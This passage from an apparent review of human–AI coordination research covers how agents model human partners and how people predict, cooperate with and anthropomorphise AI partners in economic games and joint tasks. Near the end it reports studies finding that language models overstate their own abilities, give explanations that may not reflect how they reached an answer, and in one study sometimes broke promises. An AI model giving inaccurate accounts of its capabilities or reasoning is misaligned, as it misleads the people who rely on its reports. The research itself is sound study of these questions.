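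It isn't yet clear whether practising with such partners helps an agent work with people. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 participants but have so far reported only games between programs. Their agent averaged 251 across four kinds of artificial partner, compared with 252 for population-based training and 244 for Fictitious Co-Play. They point out that researchers rarely check whether rankings in cross-play predict rankings with people, and designed the planned study to test this.

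### Inferring goals from actions

The methods so far teach an agent how people behave without representing what they want. Goal inference starts with a list of possible goals and an estimate of how much each action would help with each goal. The agent then watches what the person does and calculates a probability for every goal. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

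P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value is how much the action helps with the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows, they almost always choose the best option. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, from actions to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Suppose a cook is heading for either the onions or the dishes, and both are equally likely at first. Every step goes towards one or the other, and a step towards the thing the cook wants is worth 1 more than a step away from it. A cook who wants the onions steps towards them with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a cook who wants the dishes steps towards the onions with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Each step towards the onions therefore multiplies the odds that the cook wants them by e^β, so after two such steps the odds are e^(2β) to 1.

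| Assumed β | Chance of stepping the right way | Odds on onions after two steps | Belief in onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

If the person's β is really 0.5, an agent that assumes 2 is far too confident. The agent would need to see eight steps in the same direction, not two, to justify a belief of 98%.

Overconfidence matters most when a wrong guess does a lot of harm. Suppose helping with the right goal earns 10 points, helping with the wrong one loses 30, and waiting earns nothing. Helping is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 75% sure. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 waits for a third step, which raises its belief to 82%. An agent that assumes β = 2 is already 88% sure after one step, so it helps straight away and expects to gain about 5 points. If the person's β is really 0.5, that guess is right only 62% of the time, and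 the agent loses about 5 points on average. Assuming too little rationality is also a mistake, because the agent waits when it could already have helped.

The formula also treats each mistake as independent, although people often repeat theirs. If a cook always takes the long way round, past the onions, every step gives misleading evidence, and the agent counts each step separately. Simmons and colleagues mention an approach by Laidlaw and Dragan that models a range of plausible ways such a person might behave. Computation is another difficulty. Someone usually has to specify the possible goals in advance, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of goals and agents.

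### Writing the partner's behaviour as a program

A person can predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do without knowing where the pedestrian is going, because people wait for the green light and then walk. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. A language model receives a record of someone's moves and writes a set of short Python programs that could have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to assign each program a probability based on how well it fits the record, and combines the most likely programs to predict the next move.

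Each program predicts one move at a time. To allow for people who stray from their routine, ROTE gives the predicted move a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible moves and ε at 0.1, the predicted move has a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%. If two programs are equally likely and only one predicts the person's next move correctly, that program's probability rises from 50% to 98% after one move. If the person strays more often than ε allows, the system will become overconfident, a problem that β can also cause.

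To test ROTE on human behaviour, Jha and colleagues asked 10 people to carry out routines in a simple grid world, such as patrolling or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a recording and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these observers, and more accurate than behaviour cloning, goal inference or a language model that predicted the next move directly. The observers were better at predicting some routines, including moving the pink blocks.

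The programs are slow to write but fast to run, so ROTE can predict many steps ahead with little computation. A program inferred on one map can also predict the same routine on another. But the test suited the method, because the participants acted alone and followed routines that the researchers had first written as programs. A cook who changes plan whenever the AI gets in the way would be harder to describe in a few lines of code.

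### What a language model already contains about people

A language model can make predictions about a partner before it has seen them do anything, because its training text is full of descriptions of how people behave. Given a description of the situation, it produces a prediction or an action, though its picture of people may not be accurate.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large record of human choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would follow expected value, the average payoff, more closely than they do. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so expected value favours it over a certain $5, but plenty of people would take the $5. In terms of the onion example, the models assumed too high a β.

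The same study found that when the models inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choices, their answers correlated strongly with people's. People also tend to overrate each other's rationality, so a model can interpret behaviour much as a human observer would and still predict it badly.

It is less clear whether newer models make this mistake, because most recent studies look at what models choose for themselves, not what they expect people to choose. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that letting models reason before answering made their choices more consistent and moved them towards expected value. Qwen3-4B, a small model they examined in detail, switched abruptly from the certain amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more on average. It also showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to feel a loss more strongly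 than an equal gain. If such a model used its own choices to predict people's, it would overrate their rationality. However, Qwen3-4B didn't always follow expected value, since it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones even when nothing suggested the unknown odds were worse.

Other results are evidence against excessive rationality. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, instead of a routine replacement, made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the expensive version. Neither larger models nor extra reasoning reliably reduced this effect. Context influences people similarly.

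The resemblance was partly superficial, though. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that thinking of something as a treat makes people care less about its price and more about its quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model that makes human-like choices through a different process may well mispredict what a person will do when the price changes.

Results from games are also mixed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people at rock-paper-scissors. The models used human habits, such as choosing a move according to whether they had just won or lost, but applied them more rigidly. Against one program that followed a fixed rule, people won on average 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. Against another, the models did better than people. The models dated from 2025 or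 earlier, and GPT-5's strong results at the same game, described in the previous section, suggest that this weakness may have faded.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small models to play as humans with a limited ability to calculate. When partners kept changing, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, whereas people in an earlier experiment cooperated 28.5% of the time. The models portrayed people as too cooperative, rather than too rational. The experiment was small and the models were far weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems.

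*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 comparisons between models and people and proposes a single explanation for the differences: models reproduce the textbook solution to a game, while people depart from it because their capacity to calculate is limited. This fits guessing games, where models answer closer to the equilibrium, but it fits the prisoner's dilemma poorly, because the textbook solution is to defect and models often cooperate more than people do. Teo worked largely from abstracts, so the list is more useful as a guide to the literature than as a measure of the size of the differences.

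These studies make it doubtful that overrating human rationality is the only error models make about people, or that they make the same error in every task. The studies don't show that newer models have stopped overrating it. Settling that would require repeating the 2024 comparison with current models and asking them directly what people will choose.

### Adding explicit social norms

Yang and colleagues tested whether what language models have learned about people is enough for a real-time task. At 6,924 moments in their recorded crossings, they had a model replace one of the players for two seconds while the other player's recording continued. Of the five models, all lightweight versions from 2025 or 2026, four raised the risk of collision above the human players' level. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, lowered it but yielded too often. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention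 first did not significantly reduce the risk.

The researchers then compared successful crossings with unsuccessful ones and identified three norms. The first is that it should become clear early on who will go first. They measured this by the entropy of the possible outcomes,

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first and that they collide. Entropy is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. It fell quickly in smooth crossings and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision. The second norm is that one player should claim priority and the other should yield. The third is that priority should usually go to whoever has the advantage, for example because they are closer or faster.

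Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues wrote the norms into the instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. They did the same with three other sets of instructions: a neutral description of the game, a request to infer the other player's intention, and a warning to avoid collisions. Another 24 people then played against all four networks.

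With the norms, the two players' combined score was nearly four times what it was with the neutral description, and 43% higher than pairs of people had achieved in the first experiment. But it was only 12% higher than with the warning about collisions, so the network given only that warning also outscored the human pairs, by about 28%, and caution alone accounts for much of the improvement. The request to infer intentions also raised the score above that with the neutral description, though it had made no significant difference with the recordings. The score with the norms was still 51% higher than with this request.

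The agent with the norms also outscored every imitator trained on human crossings, although only in games between programs. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four small imitators and one game. The third norm does show that an explicit rule can help. Without it, copies of the same agent scored lower when they played each other, because they had no way to decide who should go first. This is the lane problem again, and the norm solves it by using who is closer or faster as a focal point.

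## What people expect an AI partner to do

People also form partner models of AI agents, usually from much less evidence than an agent trained on thousands of recorded games has. Researchers can survey people about what they expect, but respondents lose no money by answering carelessly. Economists therefore have people play games with AI for money, so that a player who misjudges the AI may earn less.

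### Guessing against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version of Nagel's guessing game for a prize of £3, which tied winners shared. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 on average.

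Much of the difference came from students who chose 0, the equilibrium answer. Three chose it against people and 11 against the chatbots. Asked why, six of the 11 wrote that language models could reason their way to 0 or would know similar puzzles. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate by picking 0 so that everyone would share the prize. This reason is odd, since sharing doesn't make the prize any bigger and everyone would also tie if they all picked some other number. Still, these four seem to have expected more goodwill from a chatbot than from another student.

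Practice may explain part of the gap. Every student played against humans first, in several versions of the game, and may have understood it better by the time they played against the chatbots. In one of the four sessions, the human game used for the comparison was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average choices shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant, although students still chose 0 three times as often against the chatbots.

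Both chatbots had in fact chosen 50, but underestimating their numbers cost the students nothing. If two players choose 50 and a student chooses x, the target, two thirds of the average, is

⅔ × (50 + 50 + x) / 3 = (200 + 2x) / 9

A student who chooses a number x below 50 wins if the target is closer to x than to 50, that is, if it is below the midpoint, (x + 50) / 2. This is true when x > −10, so every choice from 0 to 49 wins. With x = 0, for example, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 from the student's choice and 27.8 from the chatbots' choice of 50. Students who chose 0 hoping for a three-way tie worth £1 won the full £3.

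By the same algebra, a player always wins by undercutting two opponents who choose the same number. The chatbots were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which are now very old. Later models have answered about 18 in similar games. If both opponents chose 18, a choice of 0 would still win, but the students' average choice of 23 would lose.

Small errors matter more in a coordination problem. The students could be wrong by 50 points and still win, but in the lane problem, a person who assumes that an order-0 AI uses even one step of reasoning picks the same lane as the AI and crashes.

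### The machine penalty

People who expect an AI to cooperate don't always cooperate in return. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, and to feel less guilty about exploiting machines, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty.

The main evidence comes from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), in which people played a single game online with either a human or an AI agent. The AI was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and the researchers told participants that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

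In one Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When the first player handed over the decision, 75% of second players chose the even split with a human partner and 34% with an AI partner.

In the other three games (the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt), both players chose at the same time. In Chicken, a player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but two defectors both get nothing. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and a defector gets 50 whatever the other player does.

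| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human, and none of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. Distrust therefore doesn't explain why they took advantage of the AI more than of humans.

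The Stag Hunt is the closest of these games to a coordination problem, and the only one without a significant gap in cooperation between human and AI partners. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 100p on average and defecting earns 50, so anyone who thinks their partner is more likely than not to cooperate should do the same. Exploiting a cooperative AI would have earned people less, and most didn't do it. However, among people who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people were less confident in their predictions about the AI. In a kitchen with one shared score, ill will towards machines is probably a minor problem, but doubt about what the machine will do could still hurt the team.

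The clearest measure of guilt comes from a game in which the partner first takes a risk to do the player a favour. When the partner was human, 43% of players returned the favour, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Players who took advantage of the AI also reported feeling much less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

Earlier brain-imaging research also suggests that people put less effort into imagining a machine's mental states than a person's. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) describes a study of rock-paper-scissors in which a region associated with inferring other people's beliefs became active when the opponent was human, but not when it was a machine following a known algorithm. Unfair offers from a machine also produced a weaker response in a region associated with negative emotions. Putting in less effort is reasonable when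 people already know the algorithm, because they can then model their partner without theory of mind.

It may also be reasonable to feel less guilty, since a program has no use for money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this with 1,198 people online. Participants cared substantially more about the machine's earnings, and returned its favours more, when they knew a human would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. But the human beneficiary may need to be fairly concrete for this to matter. In a repeat of the Trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it.

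The penalty also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players split the points evenly with a human and 56% with an AI, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates were almost identical, at 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The results are stronger evidence for a smaller penalty in Japan than for no penalty, but they make it unlikely that people everywhere react to machines as the Americans did.

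### A repeated game with GPT-5.2

In all of these games, partners met only once, so a player who exploited the AI never had to deal with it again. Most joint work involves repeated interaction. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of them played with GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. The first number in each cell is the participant's points and the second is the partner's.

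| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Participant defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

After every round, the match had an 80% chance of continuing, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven matches, each with a fresh copy of the AI that had no memory of earlier matches.

In a single round, defecting always earns more. Over a whole match, it may not. Suppose the partner follows a rule called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. A participant who always cooperates can expect

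30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points

and one who always defects can expect

37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points

Cooperation can therefore last even between two selfish players. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.35. In this game δ is 0.8, well above the threshold.

But always defecting is also the best reply to a partner who always defects, and each player then earns 85 points. The repeated game therefore has good and bad equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose a participant thinks the partner will play grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. Playing grim trigger then earns 150p + 68(1 − p) on average, because a player who starts by cooperating with a defector gets nothing in the first round and 17 in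 each later one. Always defecting earns 105p + 85(1 − p). Grim trigger earns more on average if p is above 17/62, or about 27%, so a participant needs only modest confidence that the AI will play it too.

Anwar and Georgalos varied whether participants could chat with their partner before choosing. The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated.

| Partner and chat | Cooperation |
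|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation produced almost all of the effect. The AI behaved much the same with or without chat, cooperating in the first round of about 90% of matches or more. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of matches, and the human defected first in nearly all of those.

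GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Constant defection earns 105 points against either this rule or grim trigger, while constant cooperation earns 150. So the roughly 40% of participants without chat who played as if they had decided always to defect were not exploiting the AI profitably. They may have expected the AI to defect too, or failed to foresee that it would retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

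Participants cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and fell to 3 points in the last three matches. This is good evidence that people do not cooperate less with an AI than with a person in this setting, but weak evidence that they prefer an AI partner.

The researchers also estimated which rules people were following. When they could chat before every round, 40% played tit-for-tat with a human partner and almost nobody did with the AI. The most common rule with the AI was unconditional cooperation, which 40% of participants appeared to follow, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. This is surprising because GPT-5.2 usually responded to a defection by defecting, and it kept punishing for longer than people did.

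An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically until somebody defects. In the condition with an AI partner and chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection. Many of the apparently unconditional cooperators may have been ready to retaliate but never had a reason to.

The design also had no human pairs playing without chat, so it cannot show whether talking helps more with an AI than with a person. The conditions with one chat per match and with an AI chat before every round took place in Lancaster, and the other two took place in Birmingham, so the comparisons with and without chat, and between human and AI partners, also compare two groups of students. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a jump of 35 percentage points, but they could explain one of 8. Human pairs also had only 40 seconds to chat, while people talking to the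 AI had 120.

### When the partner's label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty even without communication. Their 236 participants played a ten-round public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put in a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each token contributed therefore produced 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.375 to the player who contributed it.

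The fourth player was a bot, but the researchers told some groups it was human and others it was an AI. Average contributions differed by less than half a token between these groups, and a statistical test ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens. Under either label, people contributed more after rounds in which the others had been generous. In a prisoner's dilemma afterwards, people who had played with an "AI" cooperated about as much as those who had played with a "human".

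This is weaker evidence than it looks that people respond to what a group does and ignore who is in it, because participants saw only the group's total and never what each player had given. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round, some matched the previous average and some gave nothing, yet these differences had no significant effect on people's contributions. If people barely reacted to how much the fourth player gave, it's not surprising that its label didn't matter either. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups with anonymous feedback, and they point to work by Makovi and colleagues that did find a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

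### Reconciling the results

Communication doesn't always remove the machine penalty, though it is the obvious explanation for why Anwar and Georgalos found none. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and participants knew whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The researchers instructed the LLM agents to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest but leaned slightly towards its own.

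People often agreed to cooperate with all three kinds of agent, but only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. Participants cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents than with people, even though they could talk to these agents and the agents kept every promise. The fair agents occasionally broke promises, and across all agents, people cooperated most when broken promises were rare but not absent. But the fair agents also talked and reasoned differently from the others, so this does not establish that an AI should occasionally break promises.

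Meeting the same partner again makes a promise more valuable. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a participant could exploit an agent and never see it again. Anyone who tried this on GPT-5.2 faced retaliation in the next round. But repetition alone didn't produce much cooperation. Participants who played the same repeated game without chat cooperated only 49% of the time. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a similar 2019 study in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with bots. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were bots.

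Newer models may have helped, since the program that people exploited in 2021 couldn't hold a conversation. But GPT-5.2 was the partner both with and without chat, so model quality alone can't explain the difference between 49% and 84%. None of these studies compared an old model with a new one in otherwise identical conditions.

Most of the results fit the explanation that people cooperate when they can predict that the AI will cooperate but stop if they don't. GPT-5.2 behaved this way in every condition, but without chat people had to find this out by playing, and many defected before they had. In the chats, GPT-5.2 usually stated a rule such as tit-for-tat and then followed it.

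On this account, the same expectation can lead to opposite behaviour. A person who is sure that the AI will cooperate can gain 7 points by defecting in a one-round game, but does better to keep cooperating in a long match. People cooperated with the fair agents, however, even though no agent could retaliate in a later round. Wang and colleagues think these agents established a norm, because participants who played with them expected other participants to cooperate too.

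To test these explanations, researchers could ask people to predict the AI's choices before and after a chat, and vary whether the AI retaliates. If the chat changes people's choices but not their predictions, it must work through something else, such as a sense of obligation to keep a promise. Anwar and Georgalos found some sign of this. Players who said they would cooperate if their partner did almost always kept their word, but they carried out their threats to punish a defection only half the time.

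## Where human-like assumptions about AI mislead

In the games described above, people mainly had to guess whether an AI would cooperate. In joint work they also have to guess what it can do, what it knows and whether it will keep behaving the same way. Most people know far more about other people than about AI, so they tend to answer these questions as if the AI were a person. This is an example of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental states, motives or patterns of ability to something that is not human.

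*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for why people anthropomorphise. One is that seeing minds everywhere helped our ancestors, because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the reverse. Conversation makes the habit harder to resist, since until recently only people could hold a varied conversation.

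Four assumptions of this kind can spoil joint work: that an AI finds hard what people find hard, that its fluent talk of beliefs and intentions reveals how it makes its choices, that it has stable preferences and one identity across sessions and copies, and that a test built for people measures the same ability in a machine. (Language models can make a similar mistake in the other direction, by assuming that people are more rational than they are.)

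### What people find hard and what an AI finds hard

Someone who works with an AI sees it do a few tasks and has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

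For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Its predictions suggest that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour makes them doubt the AI's knowledge of chemistry, while a right answer to the same question makes little difference.

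When people assume that an AI's skills build on each other as a person's do, a stronger model can be the worse partner. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. People give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They trust the second with all three subjects, and if these come up equally often, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

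To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α sets how much a wrong answer counts compared with a right one. Someone with this α should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best of eight models, at 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. That last difference is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it would be rash to conclude that weak models are safer. But GPT-4's clear lead did disappear once mistakes became expensive.

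In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. They measured the difficulty of 414 school maths problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its mistakes were unrelated to human difficulty. Participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10 percentage points of extra human difficulty, their predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the predictions for ChatGPT should not have fallen at all.

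In joint work, the resulting error is a bad division of labour. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to the AI. After each one, they learned whether their choice had solved it. The success rates were:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems people find hard | 23% | 66% |

Participants finally assigned ten easy and ten hard problems to humans or the AI. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI results in an average of 14.4 problems solved, compared with 13.2 when the AI gets everything. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability will tend to give everything to the AI, because they expect a solver that beats people at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too.

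When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in active sentences, 34% of participants gave it all the work and 55% found the best division, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups were small, and the researchers chose success rates that made overuse likely, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people who overrate an AI also reduce their own effort and checking.

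Human-like expectations can also make people give up on a good partner. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. One group saw answers that misread the question in ways a person might, and the other saw answers that missed it completely. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but after seeing them, 49% of the first group and only 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles.

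A newer experiment did not find the same penalty for strange mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant.

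The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so a small penalty remains possible. It also made the pattern of errors easy to notice by showing participants ten results in order of difficulty, then a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with an unusual pattern of strengths if they can see the pattern. That would fit the earlier results, since Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result before revising their predictions.

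People also carry expectations about an AI from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed across the three tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would justify. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

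The models tested in the two 2024 papers are long out of date, and current ones have little trouble with school maths. So the results are more useful as evidence about how people generalise than about what AI gets wrong.

### An AI's account of its own choices

When a human cook says they are going to fetch the onions, they normally intend to, and that intention guides what they do next. A language model can produce the same sentence because it fits the conversation, whether or not anything in the program will make it fetch onions. A partner who takes the sentence as a commitment will leave the onions to the model, and they may not get fetched.

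Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They also warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its thoughts. The steps it writes before an answer are also generated text, and they may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

An explanation can help a partner predict what a model will do even if it is not a perfect record of the model's reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model uses the explanation to predict how the first will answer an altered version of the question. The explanations contained useful information for every model tested, including some that an outside observer could not have supplied. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users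 Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also made people's predictions more accurate, though the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. People also became more confident, which is an advantage only if their accuracy increases to match.

Models are less reliable at judging what they can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that they overestimated their ability to solve tasks and remained overconfident partway through multi-step tasks. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. A person dividing up the work should therefore rely more on an AI's record than on its assurances.

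Short-term promises may be a better guide. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, GPT-5.2 usually told its partner what rule it would follow and then followed it. However, the rule was simple, and the model made and kept the promise within one short match.

### Preferences and identity across sessions

An AI may keep no record of earlier sessions, which can mislead people who expect it to remember working with them as a colleague would. Suppose a person and an AI cook agree on Monday that the person will fill the pot and the AI will serve. On Tuesday the person opens a new session, in which the AI has no record of the agreement and fills the pot by default. The person fills it too, and the team scores 0 until one of them changes. If the person had tossed a coin each round to choose a task, the team would have averaged 10 points a round. Some products save notes between sessions,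 so users have to find out whether theirs will preserve an agreement.

Telling one copy of a model about a change of plan doesn't inform another copy, even though their shared name and manner may make them look like one colleague in two places. A second copy's review of the first one's work is also not an independent check, since both may make the same mistake.

Assuming that an AI has stable preferences can also mislead. Freire and colleagues cite studies in which models' expressed values depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and their moral judgements were inconsistent from case to case. A person who asks an AI once whether it prefers speed to accuracy, and plans a month of joint work around the answer, may be relying on a preference that would change if the question were reworded. The review also describes a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to think of a model's dialogue as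 role-play. On this view, the instructions and the conversation so far determine which character the model plays, so they predict its behaviour better than the AI's name does.

### Seeing more of a mind without relying on it more

Developers and journalists often describe language models in human terms, and this affects what people believe about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

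| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional and related, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Even after watching the companion video, people attributed only some human traits to the models. They rated the models fairly high on memory and reasoning but gave them almost no chance of getting tired. They also trusted the models' output less than people who had seen the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

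Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people, who also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised people's ratings of the AI's mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

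The machine video had a narrower effect. When Theta's answer contradicted itself, agreement with it fell from 85% to 62% overall, but from 87% to 57% among people who had watched the machine video. Thinking of the AI as a machine seems to have made people slightly more alert to a visible fault. It was less useful against errors that people could not notice, and across all groups, people were no more likely to agree with Theta when it was right than when it was wrong.

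These results seem at odds with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that presenting the AI as human-like changed how people used it. This may be because their participants had 60 chances to draw conclusions from the AI's successes and failures, whereas Theta's users never learned whether it had been right. A mistaken idea of ability misleads people when they draw such conclusions.

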